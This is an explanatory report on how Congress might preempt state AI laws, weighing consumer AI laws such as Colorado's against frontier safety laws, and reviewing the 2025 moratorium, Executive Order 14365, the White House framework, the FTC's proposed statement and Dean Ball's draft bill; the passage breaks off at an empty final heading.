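# Federal preemption deals that separate state consumer AI laws from frontier AI safety rules

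## What are consumer AI laws, frontier safety laws and preemption?

Congress can override, or preempt, state law. States have passed many laws on artificial intelligence, but Congress has passed no general one, and since 2025 members of Congress, think tanks and AI companies have argued over whether it should override the state laws. Two kinds of state law matter most in this argument. A consumer AI law deals with the effects of AI on individuals, such as discrimination in hiring or lending, personalised pricing, or a chatbot that does not disclose that it is one. A frontier safety law puts duties on the few developers of the most capable models, because such a model might contribute to a catastrophe. Congress has to decide which of these laws to override and what to enact in return. Under some proposals, supporters of a national rule for frontier developers would accept the loss of certain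 state laws to get it.

### How federal law displaces state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law overrides state law to the contrary. Lawyers call this preemption. The Congressional Research Service's primer *Federal Preemption* (2023) divides it into express and implied preemption. Preemption is express when a federal statute specifies which state laws it overrides. For example, once a federal car safety standard is in force, a state may keep its own standard on the same aspect of a vehicle's performance only if the two are identical.

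Implied preemption needs no such clause, because courts infer it from the structure and purpose of the federal law. One form is conflict preemption, which applies when nobody could obey both laws or when the state law stands in the way of what Congress set out to do. The Supreme Court illustrated the first situation with a federal ban on avocados with more than 7% oil and a state ban on avocados with less than 8%, which would leave growers with nothing they could lawfully sell. The second arose when Massachusetts restricted its agencies from buying from companies that did business with Burma. The Court held that this interfered with federal sanctions, even though the state and Congress shared the same goal.

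Under the other form, field preemption, federal law takes over a whole subject and displaces even state laws that agree with it. Arizona, for example, could not make it a state crime to break the federal rule that foreign nationals must carry registration papers. But courts are reluctant to find that Congress has occupied a field, and a state law is more likely to survive if it is generally applicable, meaning it covers AI or gas pipelines only as it covers everything else. The Supreme Court let state antitrust claims against natural gas pipelines proceed for roughly that reason.

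Congress also decides how much state law a federal rule displaces. A federal ceiling bars states from requiring more than federal law does, while a floor displaces only weaker state rules. The federal law on electronic fund transfers is a floor. It overrides inconsistent state laws, but a state law that gives consumers greater protection does not count as inconsistent. Some statutes also specify who judges which law is more protective. Under the federal law on real estate closings, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau decides whether a state law is inconsistent, and it may not find a state law inconsistent if that law protects consumers better.

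A savings clause lists the state laws that a preemption clause leaves untouched. Under the one in the car safety statute, a manufacturer that meets the federal standards can still be liable at common law, the judge-made law under which people sue for negligence. But the clause does not protect every such lawsuit. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a case about a car without a driver's airbag, the Supreme Court held that the savings clause exempted the lawsuit from the statute's express preemption clause. The suit still failed, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several restraint systems, and a state-law duty to install airbags would have defeated that plan. In effect, the Court found a ceiling that the express clause did not contain. In 2011 it allowed a suit over a rear seatbelt, because giving carmakers a choice of seatbelt was not an important federal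 objective.

For AI, this means that a list of protected state laws does not by itself settle which laws survive. Small differences in wording also matter. The Court normally reads a clause that preempts state "requirements" to cover common-law duties, but it read a clause that preempts any state "law or regulation" on boat safety to allow negligence suits. States also cannot rely on the presumption against preemption, which holds that Congress displaces their traditional powers over health and safety only when it makes that purpose clear. The Court has applied the presumption inconsistently, and in 2016 it suggested that the presumption does not apply in express preemption cases. Several federal appeals courts have since followed that suggestion, but one has kept the presumption for areas that states have historically regulated.

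A sunset is a date on which a provision expires unless Congress renews it. The ban on state AI regulation that Congress debated in 2025, for instance, would have expired ten years after enactment.

All of these doctrines require a federal law. *Federalism & Algorithms* (2025), a law review article by David Rubenstein on how American governments divide authority over AI, points out that the absence of federal law cannot preempt state law. The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws without an act of Congress. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission voted in July 2026 to seek comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's is impliedly preempted to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC),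 an advocacy group, replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. By the end of November 2026, the main federal attempts to override state AI laws were an executive order, a White House framework and this proposed statement, none of which is a statute.

### Colorado's consumer AI law

Federal officials have targeted Colorado's AI law more directly than any other state's. Governor Jared Polis signed the first version in May 2024. It addressed algorithmic discrimination, which the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined as any unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavours people on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability. Because the definition included impact, a company could violate the Act without intending to discriminate.

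The Act covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. This definition depended on how a system was used, so a simple program that ranked job applicants could qualify, and even the most capable model was not covered unless somebody used it for such a decision.

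Duties fell on both the developer, who builds or substantially modifies a system, and the deployer, who uses it. The developer's share is the part to remember, since it is easy to think of a consumer law as a law about users. A developer had to:

- use reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination arising from the system's intended and contracted uses;
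- give deployers documentation on the training data, the system's known limitations, the tests for discrimination, the steps taken to reduce it, and the way people should monitor the system in use;
- publish a summary of the high-risk systems it offered and of how it managed the risk of discrimination;
- warn the attorney general and all known deployers within 90 days of discovering, or learning from a credible report, that a deployed system had caused discrimination;
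- hand its documentation to the attorney general on request.

A developer that complied was presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could rebut that presumption. The developer could withhold trade secrets from its disclosures to deployers and the public.

Deployers also owed reasonable care. They had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact at least once a year, and notify people before using the system to help make a decision about them. Anyone who received an adverse decision was entitled to the reasons, a chance to correct wrong personal data, and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Deployers needed the developer's documentation to do much of this. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model, for example, can hardly assess it for bias without knowing what data the seller trained it on and how the seller tested it. The Act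 therefore required developers to supply whatever deployers needed for their assessments.

None of these duties ever applied to anyone. Polis had signed the bill with a statement of "reservations" about its effect on innovation and competition. According to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026), five other leading Colorado Democrats, including Attorney General Phil Weiser and Senator Michael Bennet, shared such concerns and pressed the legislature for a delay. The start date moved from 1 February 2026 to 30 June 2026.

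On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models, sued Weiser, who as attorney general would have enforced the Act. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI claimed that the Act compelled speech and discriminated by viewpoint, regulated companies outside Colorado and burdened interstate commerce, contained key provisions that were too vague, and denied equal protection. The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April, and the court agreed. The Justice Department (2026) argued more narrowly that the Act violated equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups and because it exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The National Law Review reported that this was the first time the federal government had moved to invalidate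 a state AI law under the executive order of December 2025, which had created a task force to sue the states.

Both suits rest on the Constitution rather than a federal AI statute, so neither is a preemption case in the usual sense. If xAI won, the Colorado law would be struck down without Congress having enacted anything in its place. xAI's chances are hard to judge. In another case, against California's law on disclosing training data, a district court denied xAI a preliminary injunction, and the company appealed. No court has ruled on the merits in Colorado, because the parties jointly asked to suspend enforcement while the state rewrote its law or adopted rules. A magistrate judge granted their motion on 27 April.

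The rewrite, Senate Bill 26-189, was introduced in the Senate on 1 May, passed there by 34 votes to 1 and in the House by 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) quotes Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and a sponsor of both laws, as saying of his earlier effort, "It was pretty aggressive." The bill passed by wide margins and the state's own leaders had wanted changes for two years, so the lawsuits alone don't explain the retreat.

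The replacement law relies mainly on notice. According to the law firm Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), it removed the duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination, the deployer's risk management programme, the annual impact assessment and the 90-day report to the attorney general. From 1 January 2027 a deployer must give notice before it uses a covered system to materially influence a consequential decision. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what the decision was and what part the system played. The person may then ask for correction of inaccurate data and, so far as is commercially reasonable, review by a human with the authority to overturn the decision.

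Developers must still tell deployers what a covered system is for, how not to use it, what categories of data it was trained on, what its limitations are, and how to monitor and review it, and they must pass on material updates. According to the bill summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), developers and deployers must both keep compliance records for at least three years, and a company has 60 days to cure a violation, where a cure is possible, before the attorney general may sue. The new law creates no new right for individuals to sue, but it settles how courts divide fault between developer and deployer when someone sues for discrimination under existing law. It also voids contract clauses that would make one party cover the cost of the other's discriminatory use of such a system, and Holland & Knight (2026) told clients to review their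 AI contracts at once because of this change.

A federal clause that simply barred states from regulating AI developers would therefore override part of Colorado's law, even if its drafters in Congress meant it only for frontier laboratories.

Whether the new law will operate on schedule is uncertain. EPIC noted in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the new law removes many of the provisions at issue in court, which may make some or all of the claims moot. But xAI can still continue its challenge, because Colorado's adoption of final regulations in November 2026 started a 28-day period in which the company may ask the court to block the law. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that, under the court's order, the attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on such a motion.

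### What a frontier safety law requires

California, New York and Illinois each have a frontier safety law. These laws regulate AI models and the companies that make them, while Colorado's law regulates the use of AI in decisions. State frontier safety bills usually define which companies they cover by the computing power used to train a model and by cost or revenue, so they would not apply to a firm selling software to rank job applicants.

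Frontier safety laws also address different harms from consumer AI laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of American and international rules, finds that the state frontier bills all cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that an AI system commits with minimal human control. Most also cover loss of control over the AI itself. The bills call a harm catastrophic only above a threshold, which, depending on the bill, is between 50 and 100 deaths or at least $1 billion in damage.

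The duties themselves are fairly uniform. At the centre is the safety framework, a document in which the developer sets out how it assesses catastrophic risk from its models and what it does to reduce it. The developer must publish it, though it may redact sensitive parts. Security belongs in the framework too, above all the protection of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone who stole them could use to run the model. A model card is shorter and accompanies a particular model when it comes out, with a description of its intended uses, its limits and the results of tests. (Colorado's 2024 Act also mentioned model cards, as one way for a developer to inform deployers. The same document can serve both kinds of law.)

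An incident report notifies the government of a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or dangerous behaviour by a model. Whistleblower protection bars companies from punishing employees who report such dangers, which matters because outsiders see little of what happens inside a laboratory before release. In an audit, an independent body examines the developer's safety practices, so the public doesn't have to take the company's word for them. Audits are the contested measure. According to CSIS, legislators included outside evaluation in the California and New York bills at some stage but later removed it, while Illinois made it compulsory.

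Frontier safety laws mostly require developers to write their own safety plans and disclose them to others. Stronger requirements have failed in the states. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down entirely, and CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. A deal that gives up other state laws for a federal version of these rules would therefore secure disclosure, perhaps with audits, unless Congress goes further than the states have.

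State AI statutes can be hard to classify as either consumer AI laws or frontier safety laws. National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* describes two tracks in recent state legislation, frontier safety laws and laws about particular uses such as companion chatbots or deepfakes, and says Colorado's law doesn't fit neatly into either. The law regulates the use of AI across a large part of the economy and also covers the developers of the tools. Its purpose still makes it a consumer AI law.

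### Two trades and two other options

In the consumer-law trade, Congress preempts state consumer AI laws and enacts transparency duties for frontier developers. A loan applicant in Denver who was rejected partly because of an algorithm would lose the explanation and human review that Colorado's new law promises. She could still sue under ordinary anti-discrimination law if the federal statute left that law in place. In return, the companies that build the most capable models would owe nationwide disclosures similar to the ones that three states now require. Whether those states could keep their own frontier laws would depend on the drafting, in particular on whether the statute let states require more than the federal duties.

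In the frontier-law trade, Congress instead enacts frontier safety duties, preempts the state versions, and leaves state consumer AI laws in place, so the applicant in Denver keeps her rights. California, New York and Illinois lose their separate frontier rules, and developers follow a single national set. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill with roughly this structure, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026.

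Congress could also preempt both kinds of law. The ten-year ban proposed in 2025 would have done so. Hester and Marcus (2025) objected in *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States Off at the Knees* that it would have blocked the states even without any federal standards. Congress could instead pair a broad override with national rules on discrimination, frontier risk, or both.

Congress could also preempt neither kind of law. Courts and state legislatures would then decide whether Colorado's law and the three frontier laws survive, and companies would go on complying with each state's laws separately. Congress could still enact its own frontier duties and provide that they don't displace state law, in which case developers would have to meet both the federal and state rules.

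## Why did blanket bans on state AI laws give way to offers of a trade?

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into the budget bill that President Trump later signed as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The ban came with no federal AI rules to replace those laws. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Less than six weeks later the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

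### The ten-year moratorium

The House text covered any state or local law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. States could still have passed such laws. But Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, pointed out in the memo *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (2025) that states were unlikely to adopt laws they could not enforce.

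*Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), a white paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes three main exceptions to the ban. States could keep laws whose primary purpose was to help people adopt AI, for instance by speeding up permits. They could enforce generally applicable laws. They could also enforce provisions that carried criminal penalties, an exception the House added shortly before the vote. Ordinary civil rights and fraud statutes would have survived under the second exception, but Colorado's law would not have, because it singles out AI.

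The ban's definitions made it broader than its supporters' talk of AI suggested. An "automated decision system" included any process derived from statistical modelling or data analytics that produced a score, classification or recommendation to materially influence a human decision. On its face, that covers an ordinary credit score. Cantwell listed 17 states whose privacy laws let people opt out of automated profiling, and argued that the ban would block those provisions too. Because the ban made an exception for criminal penalties, a prosecutor could still have charged someone for spreading a sexual deepfake, but the victim could not have sued under a state law that allowed such suits.

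Even critics of the moratorium disagreed about its reach. New Hampshire bars its own agencies from using AI to manipulate or surveil the public. Haykel thought this law would probably survive because it did not seem to regulate interstate commerce, but Cantwell listed it among the laws at risk because agencies buy commercial AI systems. Courts would have had to settle many such questions.

The ban also covered frontier safety laws. Haykel noted that it would have blocked measures like New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, and the California bill the governor vetoed in 2024.

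### How the Senate came to vote 99 to 1

The budget bill moved through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. The Byrd Rule bars provisions from such bills if they are mainly about something other than the budget, and a direct ban on state regulation was hard to present as a budget matter. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a funding condition. States would have had to pause their AI rules to remain eligible for additional money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which pays for high-speed internet connections. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted this version, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington.

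The change solved the procedural problem but led to political opposition. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans thought their states already had valuable AI laws and objected to putting popular internet grants at risk. Legislators from all 50 states publicly opposed the proposal, as did 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was worried about the provision's effect on state laws protecting children's online safety and privacy. She and Cruz agreed to cut the period to five years and exempt certain state laws. She then abandoned the deal and, with Cantwell and others, offered an amendment to strike the whole provision. In a statement published by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, she said that states must remain free to protect their citizens until Congress passes its own protections, such as the Kids Online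 Safety Act and an online privacy framework.

The Senate adopted her amendment on 1 July 2025, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against. Fewer senators opposed preemption itself than the vote suggests, since even Cruz, its main sponsor, voted to remove the moratorium. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee where the provision began, said afterwards that he would keep working for preemption.

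### Why preemption needed something in return

Supporters of the ban argued that AI rules should be uniform across the country. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025) that AI "doesn't understand state borders" and that the country could not have a patchwork of 50 states. Haykel accepted part of this argument, agreeing that a single set of rules would spare startups and smaller firms the cost of complying with many. But uniformity requires a national rule, which the moratorium did not include.

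Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, an essay on how Congress and the states should divide authority over AI, argues that the moratorium on state AI laws was unprecedented because it was broad and put no federal regime in place of the state rules. When Congress overrode state law to deregulate airlines in 1978, it barred states only from regulating "rates, routes, or services". That category was narrow, Congress understood it after decades of experience, and states kept their laws on matters such as lost luggage, airport zoning and pilots' licences. Congress preempted state law as broadly as the moratorium for medical devices, but there it replaced the state rules with a detailed federal regime.

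Most supporters of a blanket ban said that federal rules would follow, rather than defending it as deregulation. Bullock replies that overriding state laws first makes federal rules less likely, because it removes much of the political pressure on Congress to write them. It also stops anyone from learning which state laws work. Despite the talk of a patchwork, he wrote in late 2025 that the state AI laws then in effect placed no significant burden on developers or deployers. He did grant that premature regulation can be hard to undo, which is the better reason to preempt state laws early.

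Senate procedure also leads to a trade. Outside reconciliation, a minority of senators can filibuster a bill by refusing to end debate, and overcoming them takes 60 votes. Bullock calculated in November 2025 that Republicans would need seven Democratic senators, though the 2026 midterm elections might change that number. Democrats had just voted unanimously against a bare ban, so they would want something in return for their votes. Reconciliation is not an easy alternative, because a requirement that frontier developers publish their safety plans has little to do with the budget. The Byrd Rule would probably exclude it, even if it allowed a funding condition.

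Bullock still thought that no deal was the most likely outcome. If Congress did make one, he wanted it to preempt state laws only on the subjects the new federal law covered. In a frontier-law trade, for example, a law with federal whistleblower protections and transparency duties for frontier developers could preempt state laws on those two subjects. A consumer-law trade seems to fail this test, because Congress would enact rules on one subject and override state laws on another. Yet Bullock praised the best-known version, by the policy writer Dean Ball, for defining the state laws it would preempt more carefully than other proposals did and for limiting the override to three years. He declined to judge whether the exchange was a good one.

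### Attempts to preempt without a trade

On 20 November 2025, Republican leaders began another attempt at a bare ban, this time by trying to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress treats that bill as one it must pass, so a disputed provision attached to it is harder to block. The sponsors had not published their text when Bullock wrote four days later, so it is hard to say exactly which state laws they meant to override. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) describes the proposal as the same moratorium and reports that the effort failed.

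Five months after the Senate refused to tie broadband funds to state AI policy, Trump tried to tie part of them by executive order. In the White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025), signed on 11 December, he told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States on the list would lose access to BEAD broadband money for purposes other than building networks, as far as federal law allowed. Other agencies were to consider whether they could withhold discretionary grants from a state unless it agreed not to enforce its AI law.

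The only state law the order names is Colorado's. Trump complained that the law's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to "produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. But two of the order's instructions could also reach frontier safety laws, which consist largely of disclosure duties. The order required Commerce to identify laws that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and it required the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

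An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it cannot repeal a state statute. Taft's *Executive Order 14365*, a law firm's summary, notes that this order overturned no existing or proposed state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law is unconstitutional or that an existing federal rule preempts it, and there are few federal AI rules to cite. The Justice Department relied on equal protection when it joined the suit against Colorado. The threat to funding may matter more, because a state can give up a law to protect its grants even if no court has ruled against the law.

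In the order, Trump also promised a proposal for Congress. He told his advisers not to recommend preempting state laws on child safety, most aspects of data centres, or a state's own purchase and use of AI, but he made no such exception for frontier safety laws.

#### Utah's HB 286

Two months later, events in Utah left little doubt that the administration also opposed state frontier laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed an AI Transparency Act, HB 286. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill covered developers that trained models with more than 10^26 computing operations and placed its heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. These companies would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Whistleblowers would have gained a right to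 sue. Companies with large chatbots that minors were likely to use would also have needed a child protection plan.

On 12 February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

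The letter is strong evidence of what the administration wanted, but it had no legal force, and the bill may have failed for other reasons. Utah is a Republican state, the bill's author was a Republican, and the bill had nothing to do with algorithmic discrimination. The December order had promised to spare child protection laws, so the administration more likely objected to the bill's frontier duties than to its child protection plan. Republican primary voters seem not to have minded the bill, since Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in June with 69.5% of the vote.

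#### The March 2026 framework

On 20 March the administration published the legislative proposal that the order had called for. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress to override state laws on both frontier safety and the use of AI. It rules out frontier safety laws almost completely, saying that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", which it says crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. The test for laws on the use of AI is looser. States should not "unduly burden" people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it. Rejecting a loan application is lawful without AI, so Colorado's duty to explain an automated rejection would be open to challenge if a court or agency found the burden undue.

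The framework would also stop states from penalising developers for what third parties unlawfully do with their models. States would keep their authority over zoning and their own use of AI, as well as their generally applicable laws, including those that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. The mention of consumer protection may not save Colorado's statute on automated decisions, because it refers to generally applicable laws and the statute is not obviously one of those.

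In return, the framework proposes that Congress enact some duties for companies, but none for frontier developers. AI services likely to attract minors would need age checks and features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm, and a federal law would protect people from unauthorised digital copies of their voice or likeness. Frontier developers would not have to publish a safety framework, report incidents or submit to audits. The only passage on frontier models asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand them and make plans to deal with any concerns, partly by consulting the developers. The framework also opposes creating a new federal body to make AI rules.

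On frontier safety, the March proposal has the same main defect as the moratorium, because states would lose their rules and Congress would not replace them with anything comparable. Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026), in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, call the proposal's recommendations nonbinding. It matters mainly as a bargaining position and as an acknowledgement that the administration needed Congress.

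#### The FTC's proposed statement

The December order had also required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the ban on deceptive business practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act preempts state AI laws. The commission released a draft on 1 July 2026, almost four months late. The draft targets state consumer AI laws, with Colorado's as the main example.

Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) lays out the commission's argument. AI companies lead customers to expect, expressly or by implication, that their systems are meant to give accurate answers that serve the user's aims. A company that secretly steers answers towards some other aim therefore deceives its customers. A state that holds developers liable for discriminatory outcomes gives them a reason to adjust their models' outputs, and developers who do so without adequate disclosure violate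 Section 5. State law would be no defense, and a state law that required such deception would be preempted. The commission still objects to Colorado's rewritten law because developers might be liable for discrimination by their customers.

The weak step in the FTC's argument is disclosure, because a company can obey both the state and the FTC by telling its users that it adjusts outputs to comply with anti-discrimination law. Moriarty, a lawyer who advised the commission's previous chair, concludes that the agency cannot claim the two laws are impossible to obey together, and must argue that Colorado's law obstructs the purposes of the federal one. Andrew Ferguson, the current chair, called that doctrine "incoherent" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. Arnold & Porter's lawyers suggest the agency might respond that state liability could push developers into changes too complex to disclose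 fully. That would be an obstacle of some kind, but a court would want evidence that it happens. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, joined EPIC in disputing the commission's authority to preempt state AI laws at all.

Even a final version of the policy statement would carry little legal weight, because such statements are normally the least binding form of agency guidance, according to the law firm BCLP (2026). The commission gave no date for finishing it when comments closed on 31 July. Its theory would also do little against California's or New York's frontier laws, because a duty to publish a safety framework does not require a model to give distorted answers.

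### The offers that followed

By the summer of 2026 the administration had a list of state laws it disliked but no reliable way to displace them without a statute, which would need Democratic votes. In June, a month before they introduced the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan released a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which included a three-year freeze on state AI laws.

Resistance in the states continued even with a Democrat, Trahan, as co-author. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the freeze. They warned that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize" it in court to strike down state measures. Their objection was now partly about drafting, because companies would use the override's wording to challenge every state law they wanted to escape, even those Congress had intended to leave to the states.

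## What would happen if Congress traded consumer AI laws for frontier transparency?

In the autumn of 2025 Dean Ball, who had recently worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, published a complete draft bill with a three-year freeze like the one later proposed in the Great American AI Act. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) would require the largest AI developers to publish two documents about their models and would stop states from imposing certain duties on developers for three years. It is the best-known proposal to trade consumer AI laws for frontier transparency, but it would take less from the states than its list of subjects suggests. Most laws on how businesses use AI would survive, including New York's law on personalised prices. States would mainly lose the power to tell model developers what to do about discrimination and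 mental health. They might also lose their frontier transparency laws.

### What developers would publish

A developer that had spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the previous 36 months would have to publish a safety framework. The framework would describe which capabilities the developer treats as dangerous, how it tests for them, what it does when a model reaches a threshold, and when it would halt training or deployment. It would cover much the same risks as the state frontier laws: more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. It would also cover risks from models the developer uses only internally.

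The draft requires a developer to describe when it will use outside evaluators, but not to use any. The developer must also set out its own commitments on reporting incidents, but the draft has no requirement to report incidents to a government office and no whistleblower protections, both of which California's frontier law has. Bullock judged Ball's transparency rules slightly stronger than the states', which seems right for the contents of the framework but not for incident reports or whistleblowers. The draft also does not expressly require a developer to follow its published framework, although the FTC could argue that a developer that ignored its framework had deceived the public.

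The other document is a model specification, which describes how a developer intends its model to behave. A developer would have to publish one if it averaged at least 25 million American users a month and minors might foreseeably use its products, or if it designed a language model primarily for children. The specification would list the rules that no user can override, describe how the model handles sensitive topics, and explain whose instructions prevail when the developer, a business customer and a user disagree. It would include an archive of earlier versions and the reasons for each change. An annex would describe what the developer does to protect minors from sexual content, self-harm and unlawful contact. Ball doesn't prescribe any behaviour, so a developer could adopt almost any rules as long as it published them.

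The triggers differ because the documents suit different businesses. In *Be It Enacted*, the Hyperdimensional post that accompanied the draft, Ball gives the example of Character.AI. Its companion chatbots probably have enough users to require a model specification, but the company is unlikely to spend enough on research to need a safety framework. Safe Superintelligence, a lab that plans to release nothing until it has built superintelligence, would need only the framework.

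Both duties would be permanent. The FTC would enforce them with civil penalties and could write rules on details such as how to count users. Developers could redact trade secrets and sensitive security information if they explained why and kept the full text for five years. The draft also advises courts hearing common-law suits over AI to consider how the developer distributed the model and who controlled it when the harm occurred. The clause creates no presumption for either side, so it would probably change few outcomes.

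### What states would give up

For three years, no state could "adopt or enforce" a law that places "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in four areas:

- algorithmic pricing, meaning the use of AI to set, recommend or optimise prices;
- algorithmic discrimination, intended or not, in areas such as jobs, housing, credit, insurance, education and health care;
- disclosure mandates, such as duties to label AI-generated content or to reveal a system's capabilities, limitations or safety assessments;
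- mental health, including compulsive use and the risk of self-harm.

A state law on one of these subjects would be preempted only if it regulated how developers build, train, evaluate or release models. Ball explains that states could regulate how therapists use AI, keep some AI systems out of schools, or refuse to buy them for public agencies. A state could not make a developer change its system just to serve customers there.

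Laws on deployers and users would therefore survive, as would the common law and generally applicable statutes on consumer protection, civil rights, contracts, crime and privacy. For example, a tenant could still sue for discrimination if an algorithm rejected her because of her race. It is less certain which statutes would count as generally applicable. According to an essay on the legal website Just Security, the phrase "generally applicable" in AI preemption proposals seems to come from constitutional doctrines with other purposes, and courts may give it a meaning that Congress didn't expect.

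The bar would protect far more companies than would have to publish anything. Ball counts anyone who trains or fine-tunes a model as a developer, whatever its size. A small firm that trained a program to rank job applicants would be exempt from state bias-testing duties for three years. It would not have to publish anything in return, because it would fall far below the $1 billion and 25 million thresholds.

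### Colorado, New York and California under the bar

Ball's draft would have preempted the duties that Colorado's 2024 Act placed on developers and left those it placed on deployers. It would have covered the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, because a developer can hardly meet that duty except through how it trains and tests a model. It would probably also have covered the requirement to document training data and bias tests, which mandates disclosure about training and evaluation. It is less clear whether the draft covered the duty to warn the attorney general about discrimination by a deployed system, because that duty arises after release.

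Deployers would still have had to assess their systems, notify people and hear appeals. But they would have lost their legal right to the developer's documents. A bank buying a credit-scoring model, for example, would have had to negotiate for them. Ordinary law is a poor substitute for the developer's duties. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, that courts usually find liability for discrimination after it has happened, and mostly against the employer or landlord. Suing the company that supplied the software is harder.

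Some companies that Colorado regulated as developers would get no relief, because Ball defines a developer by its work on a model. If a vendor built a hiring tool around another company's model without retraining it, Colorado could still regulate the vendor as the tool's developer. The bar would remove less from Colorado's 2026 replacement law, mainly the developer's duty to tell deployers about training data and limitations.

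New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act would survive, even though it involves two of Ball's four subjects. Future of Privacy Forum's *A Price to Pay* quotes the notice the act requires: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The act applies to anyone who sets a price using a customer's personal data, such as a shop or a delivery app. A retailer that trained its own pricing model would still have to display the notice, because the requirement doesn't govern how anyone trains or releases a model.

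The National Retail Federation challenged the law in court in July 2025, arguing that its mandatory wording was compelled speech, and the state's attorney general paused enforcement while a judge considered the case. The law took effect in November, according to *Are You Paying More Than Your Neighbor?*. In January 2026 the attorney general's office warned Instacart, a grocery delivery company, that it might have broken the law.

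Ball's pricing category would also not cover most of the other pricing bills that the Future of Privacy Forum describes. Those bills mainly restrict sellers, for example by barring them from using surveillance data to set individual prices or using AI to adjust prices in real time. *States Should Stop Trying to Regulate AI Pricing* (2026), from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, counts more than 50 AI pricing bills in 24 legislatures during 2025 and urges states to drop the effort. Ball's draft would do little to advance that goal, because it would chiefly stop states from telling the makers of pricing software how to design it.

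Ball's draft may preempt California's frontier safety law, even though he built his safety framework on it and doesn't name frontier safety as a subject closed to the states. The law requires developers to publish a safety framework and the results of model tests. That is a duty to disclose safety assessments, and it concerns how developers evaluate and release models. Unless the word "new" exempts the law, its main provisions fall within the draft's bar on state laws, and the draft would partly trade away state frontier law.

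Other provisions of state frontier laws would be safer. Whistleblower protections are not disclosure mandates, and neither is a bare duty to hire an auditor, which Illinois has since enacted. Courts might or might not treat incident reporting requirements as disclosure mandates. If they did, the country would lose compulsory incident reports and have no federal duty to replace them.

### Would the bar affect existing laws?

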